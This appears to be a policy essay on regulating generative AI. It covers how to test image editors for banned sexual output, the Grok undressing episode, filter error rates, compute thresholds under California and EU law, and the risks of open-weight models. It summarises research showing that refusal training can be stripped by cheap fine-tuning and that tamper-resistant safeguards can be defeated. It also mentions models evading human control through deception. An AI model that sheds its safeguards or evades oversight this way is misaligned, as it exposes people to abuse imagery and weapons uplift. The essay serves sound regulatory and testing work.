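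The provider can test far more thoroughly than outsiders can, because it has the weights, the filters and the records of what users ask for. But it would prefer to find no problems, so a regulator who receives a clean test report should ask how many attempts the provider made and of what kind.

### How many attempts a test needs

Because output varies, an assessor has to repeat each request. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 0.1%, the assessor needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the forbidden picture at least once. An assessor who stopped after 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of never seeing it.

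The formula also limits what an assessor can conclude when every attempt fails. If *p* were higher than about 0.1%, 3,000 attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. An assessor whose 3,000 attempts all fail can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 forbidden pictures in a million attempts. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on *p* is three divided by the number of failed attempts.

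| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit for *p* (95% confidence) | Forbidden pictures still possible per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

No test can therefore confirm that a system never produces the forbidden output, but a test can check whether the system stays within a maximum failure rate. If the law allowed one failure in 10,000 attempts, about 30,000 attempts without a failure would be enough to show compliance.

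These limits apply only to the kind of request the assessor sent. Sending one blunt request three thousand times measures how the editor handles that request, but people who badly want the picture will try something else when it fails. A good test covers many wordings, languages and source photographs, and reports the worst category as well as the average. If an assessor makes 300 attempts in each of ten categories, and attempts succeed 30% of the time in one category and never in the others, the average success rate is only 3%.

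### Lucky pictures and reproducible ones

The EU ban leaves "reproducible" undefined, but an assessor can separate luck from reproducibility by searching first and repeating afterwards.

Suppose an assessor sends 1,000 different requests and gets one forbidden picture. The average success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180, so the result shows little more than that the system can produce such a picture. The assessor then sends the successful request another 100 times. If 30 of those attempts succeed, the output is reproducible in any ordinary sense, and the first test greatly understated the danger, because anyone who learns of that request can use it. If all 100 fail, the request probably works less than 3% of the time, and the regulator has a weak case. The assessor should not count the original success in the repeat success rate, since they chose that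 request only because it had worked.

The assessor also needs a record that others can check. It should include the exact request and photograph, the date, the version of the system, the type of account, the country and the number of failures. A colleague should then repeat the test from a different account. A provider can alter a hosted system overnight, so failing to reproduce a result a month later does not refute the original finding. A statute could require the provider to keep a copy of any version under investigation so that the test can be repeated on the same system.

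For pictures of adults, the assessor can recruit volunteers who give explicit consent to each picture. The EU ban does not forbid the resulting pictures, but they are still good evidence, because an image editor that undresses a volunteer without checking for consent would do the same to a stranger.

### When the test itself is a crime

Assessors cannot test for CSAM with a consenting volunteer, because a child cannot consent. In many countries, making such an image is a crime even if the child does not exist, so an assessor who gets the system to produce one may have committed the offence that the ban is meant to prevent.

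The EU's ban on systems that generate CSAM does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The term comes from the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish people who deal in such material without a right to do so. One example of the defence in Recital 13 of the EU regulation is legitimate red-teaming to find out whether a system complies with the ban. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

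The recital removes an obstacle in the AI Act, but it cannot create the defence that a tester also needs in the criminal law of the country where the test takes place. A laboratory in one member state might therefore run a test that would expose a laboratory in another to prosecution. The recital also doesn't define who counts as a legitimate tester or set a limit on how long testers may keep the pictures.

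England and Wales chose authorisation in advance, so an authorised tester knows before starting that the work is lawful. The British government proposed the scheme in November 2025 for AI developers and for child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed. The scheme was still not operating in November 2026.

The United States has no such scheme. Federal law offers a defence to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy or report them, but it was written for people who come across the material by accident. It does not cover someone who sets out to make the material, and a tester who needs 3,000 attempts could also exceed the limit on images.

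The British arrangement is the safest of these for testers because they do not have to rely on a prosecutor's goodwill. But the government chooses the testers, so it could exclude independent researchers, who are the most likely to contradict a provider. A drafter could reduce that risk by offering the licence to any laboratory that meets published conditions on storage, access and deletion.

### Proxy tests

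Without a licence, an assessor has to infer the capability from lawful pictures. Models combine things they learned separately, so a proxy test can measure how readily a model makes a different, harmless combination.

Creţu and colleagues used images of children wearing glasses as a proxy for forbidden images. They filtered images of children out of the training data, then measured how many attempts it took to generate a child in glasses anyway. Because the filters missed a small share of the children, the filtered model needed only a few more attempts than an unfiltered one.

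Such a proxy tests the model, not the whole system. A commercial filter checks for nudity and young faces and isn't designed to block an image of a child in glasses. So the result supports a finding that CSAM is foreseeable if nobody adds further safeguards, but it can't show whether the safeguards work.

A provider can test its prompt filter and its image filter separately. To test the prompt filter without producing any images, it can disconnect the image generator, send the filter forbidden requests and record which ones it would have blocked. An organisation with legal permission to hold known CSAM can run that material through the filter that inspects finished images. Outside assessors can do neither without the provider's help, so a statute that relies on them should require the provider to give them separate access to each filter.

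The provider's own records may be better evidence than any test. American companies must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI made more than 70,000 such reports in 2026 before it sued Minnesota in late July, according to its own complaint, as cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A report doesn't necessarily mean that the system produced an image, because a company may also report an upload or a request that its filter blocked. A regulator could ask how many of the reports concerned images the system had produced. It would learn more from the answer than from a proxy test, and nobody would have to generate new CSAM.

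### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot built into the network. Anyone could change a photograph of a real person with a short written prompt and post the result with one click. People soon used the feature to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It reported that in the first 11 days, about 65% of the pictures users made with the tool were photorealistic and sexualised. That is roughly 3 million pictures, or 190 a minute, and an estimated 23,000 of them showed children. A lawyer for the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN presented these figures to Minnesota's legislators, and the Minnesota Attorney General repeats them.

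These are estimates from a sample, and the figure for children is less certain. The totals imply about 4.6 million pictures in all, and the estimated 23,000 of children make up half of one per cent of them. A sample of 20,000 pictures, for instance, would contain only about 100 of children, and chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging the age of an artificial face could matter more than chance. But no plausible error would reduce these numbers to a few isolated cases.

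It is harder to say how many of the pictures the EU ban would have covered. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, point out that many of Grok's pictures, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily count. The estimate for children has also been described in different ways. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the testimony in Minnesota gave an estimate of sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. To use this evidence, a regulator would have to reclassify the sample using the statute's definitions.

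X first responded at the start of January, when its safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By mid-January X had said it no longer let users edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also blocked certain prompts in some countries.

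Early checks found gaps in these restrictions. According to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, users across Europe could reportedly still make bikini pictures of real people on 15 January. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the changes did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant. Neither account gives a number of attempts, so they don't show how large the gaps were. A provider has to restrict the capability everywhere it offers it, and an assessor has to test every route that ordinary customers have.

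How quickly a provider responds also matters. At 190 pictures a minute, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more. A provider that takes three weeks to build a very good filter may limit the harm less than one that switches the feature off on the first day and builds the filter afterwards. xAI could evidently have switched the feature off first, because it told the court in Minnesota that it can disable image editing selectively.

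Just Security criticises the blocking by country in particular. People in countries where the tool still works can make pictures of someone in a country where it is blocked, and those pictures can reach that person's neighbours within minutes. The essay argues that X should apply its restrictions worldwide. A worldwide rule is right for output that nearly every country forbids, such as CSAM. It is more doubtful for other output, because the strictest legislature would then decide what everybody may make. For example, there is no obvious reason why Minnesota's broad definition of an intimate part should govern swimwear advertisements in Brazil.

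Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Other authorities opened investigations of X under the EU's Digital Services Act and data protection law, and French prosecutors began an inquiry. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Japan used existing laws to put pressure on X.

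Results have come more slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October. In December Vergnolle described the European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act as a test of whether regulators could enforce that law at all. Seck and Maier had argued in March that the breach was fairly plain, because very large platforms must assess a new feature's risks before launching it, and a flood of such pictures made it more than likely that X had not done so in good faith.

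Victims are already suing. Five children have brought a class action against xAI in California, two families have sued in Arkansas, and a British member of parliament has also sued. The Minnesota Attorney General says that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation lists the kinds of safeguard a provider could use, in terms that need some explanation.

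| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes unwanted pictures before training | The model can combine what is left |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | Less reliable on requests unlike its training examples |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Add standing instructions and limit what the system may return | Instructions work only if the model follows them |
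| Runtime prompt guardrails | Check each request before the model acts on it | The words may not reveal what the picture will show |
| Content classification and filtering | Inspect the finished picture | A picture does not reveal consent, and age is hard to judge |
| Usage restrictions | Limit who may use a feature, how often or for what | They restrict lawful users too |
| Abuse detection | Looks for suspicious patterns across an account's requests | The provider has to analyse what its users do |
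| Notice and action | Lets people report a picture and have the provider respond | It begins after the harm |

There is little public evidence on how well safeguards work in large hosted editors. The experiment with children in glasses suggests that data cleaning alone achieves little. The main problem with smaller services seems to be that they have no safeguards, not that their safeguards fail. AI Forensics, a European watchdog group, tried nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share and run models. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of the nine would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, and that only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

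Nine tools is a small sample, and even if AI Forensics had drawn them at random, the true share of such tools could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. But these were among the most prominent, so the finding matters whether or not it holds for the rest. It is also directly relevant to the EU's test, because a plain prompt involves no technical modification and a provider with no moderation can hardly claim to match the state of the art.

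xAI has published more about its enforcement than about its filters. By its own account, it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026, and 244 arrests followed from its reports or otherwise involved its users. The Minnesota Attorney General treats these figures as an admission that abuse is rife. xAI presents them as proof that it enforces its rules. Either could be right, because a count of caught abusers rises both when detection improves and when abuse increases. A regulator needs the number that got through as well, and the provider can estimate it by having people inspect a random sample of the pictures that its filters allowed.

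Adding safeguards helps, but by less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If a prompt filter and an image filter each miss 10% of abuse when tested separately, multiplying the rates suggests that 1% of abusive requests get past both. That assumes the image filter works as well on requests that got past the prompt filter as on the rest. If it misses half of them, 5% get through. Assessors should therefore test the complete system rather than multiply the results of separate tests.

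Seck and Maier objected that the EU's drafts did not explain which safeguards would be sufficient. They wanted providers to describe how each safeguard works and how effective they expect it to be, in enough detail for independent technologists to check. The final regulation does not set out what a provider must publish, though the European Commission could still do so in its final guidelines. At a minimum, providers should disclose the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, the number and kind of attempts, and the date and version of the system.

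### Small error rates at a large scale

Making a filter stricter lowers its miss rate but raises its false-alarm rate, and the provider's choice of how strict to make it affects far more lawful users than abusers. Suppose a hosted editor receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are abusive. If its filter misses 2% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones, it lets through 200 abusive requests a day and blocks 99,900 lawful ones.

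| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 |
| Lawful | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

The filter blocks 98% of abusive requests but lets through 200 abusive pictures a day, or 73,000 a year. About ten of every eleven requests it blocks are innocent, so a blocked request isn't proof of wrongdoing, and the provider would be wrong to report each one to the police.

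Suppose the provider makes the filter stricter, so that it misses only 1% of abusive requests but wrongly blocks 3% of lawful ones. That prevents 100 more abusive pictures a day and blocks almost 200,000 more lawful ones. Many people would accept that tradeoff for CSAM, since a user who loses a harmless picture can usually ask again, but they might not accept it for every kind of forbidden output.

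A provider can often improve a safeguard more cheaply by applying the existing filter only to the kinds of request that carry the risk. If a tenth of all requests involve editing a photograph of a real person, and all the abuse is among them, the provider can leave the other 9 million requests unfiltered. The filter would still miss 200 abusive requests, but its false alarms would fall from 99,900 to 9,900. Before accepting that a better filter would cost too much, a regulator judging whether a safeguard is reasonable should ask whether the provider has tried this.

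The balance between stopping abuse and sparing lawful users also changes with the amount of abuse. In the first days of Grok's editing tool, about 65% of the pictures were sexualised. If a filter for such pictures had the same error rates, more than 99% of its blocks would have been correct. A provider that loosens its filter to spare lawful users when abuse is rare should be able to tighten it within hours when abuse surges.

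So far the calculation treats each request separately, but people try again. Someone who faces a 2% miss rate has a 51% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture in 35 attempts. If the provider locks the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 6%. The lock reduces the chance more than halving the miss rate would. However, it also shuts out some innocent users. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent user who makes 100 requests has about an 8% chance of triggering three false alarms and losing the account. A warning and a quick appeal to a human reviewer would make the lock more tolerable.

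An assessor needs to test whether a reported fault has been fixed. Suppose a request works 30% of the time and the provider says it has fixed the fault. Nine failed attempts in a row would be enough to show that the rate has fallen, but not that the fault is gone. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the assessor needs 299 failed attempts in a row. The tests should include close variants of the request, since a provider can easily block one sentence without changing the underlying capability.

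### Does continuing control bring a continuing duty?

Sony could not improve a video recorder after selling it. Randal Picker, an American law professor, argued in *Rewinding Sony* (2005) that the *Sony* decision depended largely on this fact, which no longer held for many products. When software stays connected to its maker after the sale, the maker can learn how people use it and send out new versions. Picker therefore thought the legal test should include whether the maker keeps improving the design, as well as whether the original product had lawful uses. The U.S. Supreme Court has since refused to impose a duty of this kind in copyright law, most recently in *Cox*, but a legislature is free to adopt one.

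The argument fits a hosted image generator even better than the software Picker was writing about, because the provider can repair a fault without sending anything to users' computers. The Minnesota Attorney General uses the same point to argue that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for the consequences if it can count the illegal uses of its tool and disable the feature behind them. Recital 12 of the EU's regulation is narrower, and calls for corrective measures only where they are reasonable for the system concerned.

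The main objection is that tying a duty to control gives companies a reason to change how they operate. Some would watch their users more closely, since they could not otherwise know what to correct. An image editor that inspects every upload for abuse also inspects medical photographs and pictures that couples make for themselves. Seck and Maier raise a similar worry about checks on consent, which could require people to prove their identity and would endanger sex workers in particular. Other companies would give up control, as Napster's successors did by building software without a central index. An AI company could do the same by publishing its models' weights.

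The privacy worry is weaker for a generator than for an internet provider or a messaging service. The generator's operator must process the photograph and the request anyway, and an automatic check at that moment need not store either. Detecting abuse across an account does require some record, but a statute can limit what the operator keeps and for how long. Identity checks do raise privacy concerns, but a general editor can avoid them by refusing to make any realistic nudes of real people.

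The worry about giving up control is more serious. If only providers that host their models owe a duty, a company could face the least legal risk by making its model impossible to correct. A drafter can reduce this incentive by requiring providers to take reasonable care in deciding whether to release a model they will never be able to repair.

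## Thresholds for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks

It is usually lawful to explain how a virus enters a cell or to write code that exploits a flaw in a web server. Vaccine researchers, security engineers and attackers may all ask a model for the same text, and no one can tell from the text how they will use it. Legislators have therefore mostly avoided banning such output and instead impose extra duties, such as testing and reporting, on developers whose models pass a threshold.

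A dangerous-capability threshold depends on what a model can do, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A compute threshold depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model. Compute is a stand-in for capability because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A common way to estimate a model's training compute is to multiply its number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion fragments. That comes to roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

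### What the main texts require

| Text | Who or what it covers | Main duties | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Models with dangerous capabilities; for the time being, those above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Report to the government | No model |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
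| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, mostly from companies with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Evaluate and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | No model in advance |

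President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by capability. The model had to be broadly useful, have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model also counted if somebody could easily modify it to do these things. Supplying a model with safeguards did not exempt it.

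It made sense for the order to ignore a model's safeguards, though this would be harsh in a ban, because the order mainly required developers to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and their red-team results. The government had good reason to want to know what a model could do if somebody stole it or got around its refusals.

The order did not say how well a model had to perform. Until officials decided that, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The second threshold is a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous in one field without being large. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

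SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to a ban. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He argued partly that small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, so the law would give the public a false sense of security.

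A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations determines which companies are covered and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that sets out its own dangerous-capability thresholds and how it tests for them. The relevant risks are killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer on the law.

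The legislature removed several provisions from the bill, including independent audits from 2030, coverage of models below the compute threshold and the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions, according to a California Assembly analysis. Instead, a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the law more positively, as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and note that New York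 and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition measures how advanced a model is relative to others, not how dangerous it is. As the best models improve, an older model may no longer match them, even though it is just as useful to an attacker as before. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities. The provider can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The Act allows such models, but the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious risk.

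### Measuring uplift

A model adds little danger if it only repeats a textbook the attacker already has. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more successful people are with a model than with ordinary sources alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual method. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

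In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the model group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

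The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. So few people finished that the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the completion rate in the group with models had reached about 22%, more than three times the other group's. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

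Anthropic found a much larger effect in 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4 on a written task. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The company released the model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that they were necessary. The groups were small, and people who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. These results don't contradict each other, but a statute that requires "significant uplift" without specifying a test would let developers choose whichever kind suits them.

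The drafter also has to choose what to compare the model with. If "ordinary sources" include last year's models, each new model may add only a little, so that no single release crosses the threshold even though the total danger grows. SB 53 avoids this problem. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model.

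For cyberattacks, evaluators can often do without human volunteers, because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself. Singer and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. An evaluator can let an agent attack a copy of a network and count how often it gets in. Simpler tests are much less informative for a regulator. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on one test of attackers' knowledge. But the test was multiple choice, so it didn't measure whether the model could use that knowledge to break into a system.

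A rule based on capability can only be as good as these tests. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. As with image generators, a failed attempt to show a dangerous capability is, by itself, little proof that the model lacks it.

### How well does compute predict danger?

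In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). This weakens the case for compute thresholds. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the operation count includes training after the initial stage. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more.

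SB 53 therefore does not treat most of the Claude models released in 2026 as frontier models. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it has to produce the state's transparency reports only for such models. When the law passed in 2025, outside analysts estimated that a few models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and legislators could reasonably expect the next generation to do so too.

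A fixed compute threshold goes out of date mainly because training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, below even the EU's threshold. The drafter also has to decide which compute to count. A developer can use a large old model to write training examples for a small new one, and the small model's total will be low unless the law includes the compute used to write those examples.

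OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in method as well as compute, so it should track capability more closely than compute does. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code. These skills matter most for weapons and cyberattacks.

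Compute still has practical advantages as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can plan for the rules, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Counting operations also takes little effort, and a university laboratory that trains small models can tell immediately that it is exempt.

A filter of this kind can draw the line too broadly or too narrowly, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) puts it. A threshold set too low requires unnecessary tests of harmless models, while one set too high can leave a dangerous model unexamined. Missing a dangerous model is worse as long as the tests are affordable, so the compute threshold should be low and trigger only testing, with the expensive duties depending on the results. De Gregorio likewise recommends adjusting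 compute thresholds according to what a model can be shown to do. A regulator also needs the power to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, as the Commission can.

### Proposals to block deployment or training

None of the laws in force requires a developer to get permission before training a large model, but several proposals from 2026 would give governments more control. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic asked for a government power to stop or discourage the release of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan resembles aviation regulation, in which the authorities can ground an aircraft that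 fails its tests.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, unlike Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who propose an international agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training.

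Blocking training is harder to justify than blocking deployment, because the regulator has to decide before there is a model to test. It can look at the planned compute, the results of the developer's previous model and the developer's record on security, but it can only predict whether the new model will have a dangerous capability. A power to block training therefore depends more on proxies than any of the laws above, and the main proxy is becoming less reliable. A drafter could reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions by allowing the regulator to stop a run only at set checkpoints, after testing the partly trained model.

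In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had written for congressional offices leaked to the press. It would have treated models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He also argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

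Four days after Sacks made that comparison, Kaplan published the Claude figures, which weaken it. If some of the models that advance the frontier use less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they use less than ten times a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. To estimate roughly who would be covered today, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Hobbyists and most university groups couldn't afford that, but a well-funded start-up could, and more companies will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper.

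Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. A $2 million evaluation adds a seventh to the cost of a $14 million training run, but is a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue. California addresses this by exempting most companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so it would be better to hold all developers to the same duties and have the government run or pay for small developers' tests.

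In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection, that the company currently winning the race should not be trusted to set its pace. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports regulation, rejected the terms of Anthropic's leaked bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and thought the company had started from too weak a position. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. The company's commercial interest is a good reason for legislators to write the thresholds themselves, but it doesn't show that the thresholds would be wrong.

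### What carries over from the image bans

The EU's safeguards standard suits hosted text models fairly well, and assessors can test those models' filters with the same methods they use on image editors.

Banning the output itself works poorly for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. An assessor who gets a nude picture of a stranger out of an image editor has found the harm, but one who gets a page of virology out of a chatbot still has to show that the page helps an attacker more than a library would. Showing that may take a trial with more than a hundred people. The legal definition therefore needs to include a comparison with other sources, as both California bills did.

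An acceptable failure rate is also harder to set. Two hundred abusive pictures do roughly twice as much harm as a hundred, so a regulator can weigh them against the lawful pictures that a stricter filter would block. With weapons, nearly every dangerous answer causes no harm, but one might contribute to thousands of deaths. False alarms matter more too, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and its filter catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is dangerous. Providers can verify professionals and give them wider access, which would be excessive for a holiday-photo editor but is reasonable for a service that designs viruses or breaks into networks.

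The EU's image ban begins only when a system goes on the market or into service. For weapons and cyberattacks, some duties have to start earlier, because a thief who steals the weights gets the capability without the filters, and an agent can attack an outside network during a test. The 2023 order was right to require information about the security of the weights. A developer should also have to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights, since it cannot take them back.

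## Applying a capability rule to open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot fix the copies other people hold. This makes the EU's duty to correct misuse hard to meet for an open-weight image model (case C), so the developer has to rely almost entirely on measures it takes before release.

### What release changes

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer can close its own download page, but anyone with a copy can keep it and pass it on. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, for example, but allegedly did not prevent Chinese military use of its models.

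Whoever runs the model can also leave out its filters, so the only remaining safeguards are those inside the weights, such as refusal training and the gaps in the model's knowledge created by filtering its training data. Fine-tuning can weaken these too, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard evaluations often failed to detect.

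A developer that releases a model's weights, like Sony with the Betamax, supplies a product once and doesn't see what customers do with it. But the recorder stayed as Sony had built it, while other people keep extending a released model with adapters and easier installers. Sony also had to manufacture every machine, so a court could have stopped the supply at any time. People can copy and share a published model without its developer's help, so a rule on developers has little effect unless it applies before release.

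### How long safeguards in the weights last

Removing refusal training takes little money, data or time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples undid a text model's safety training for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Qi and colleagues got their result on both Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. Hosting therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but a host can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and close the account.

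Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported a method that held for hundreds of training steps, where earlier safeguards failed after a few. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues) re-examined this method and another, found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them, and warned that such tests easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's report that its own attacks failed to break a safeguard, unless outsiders with different methods have also tested it.

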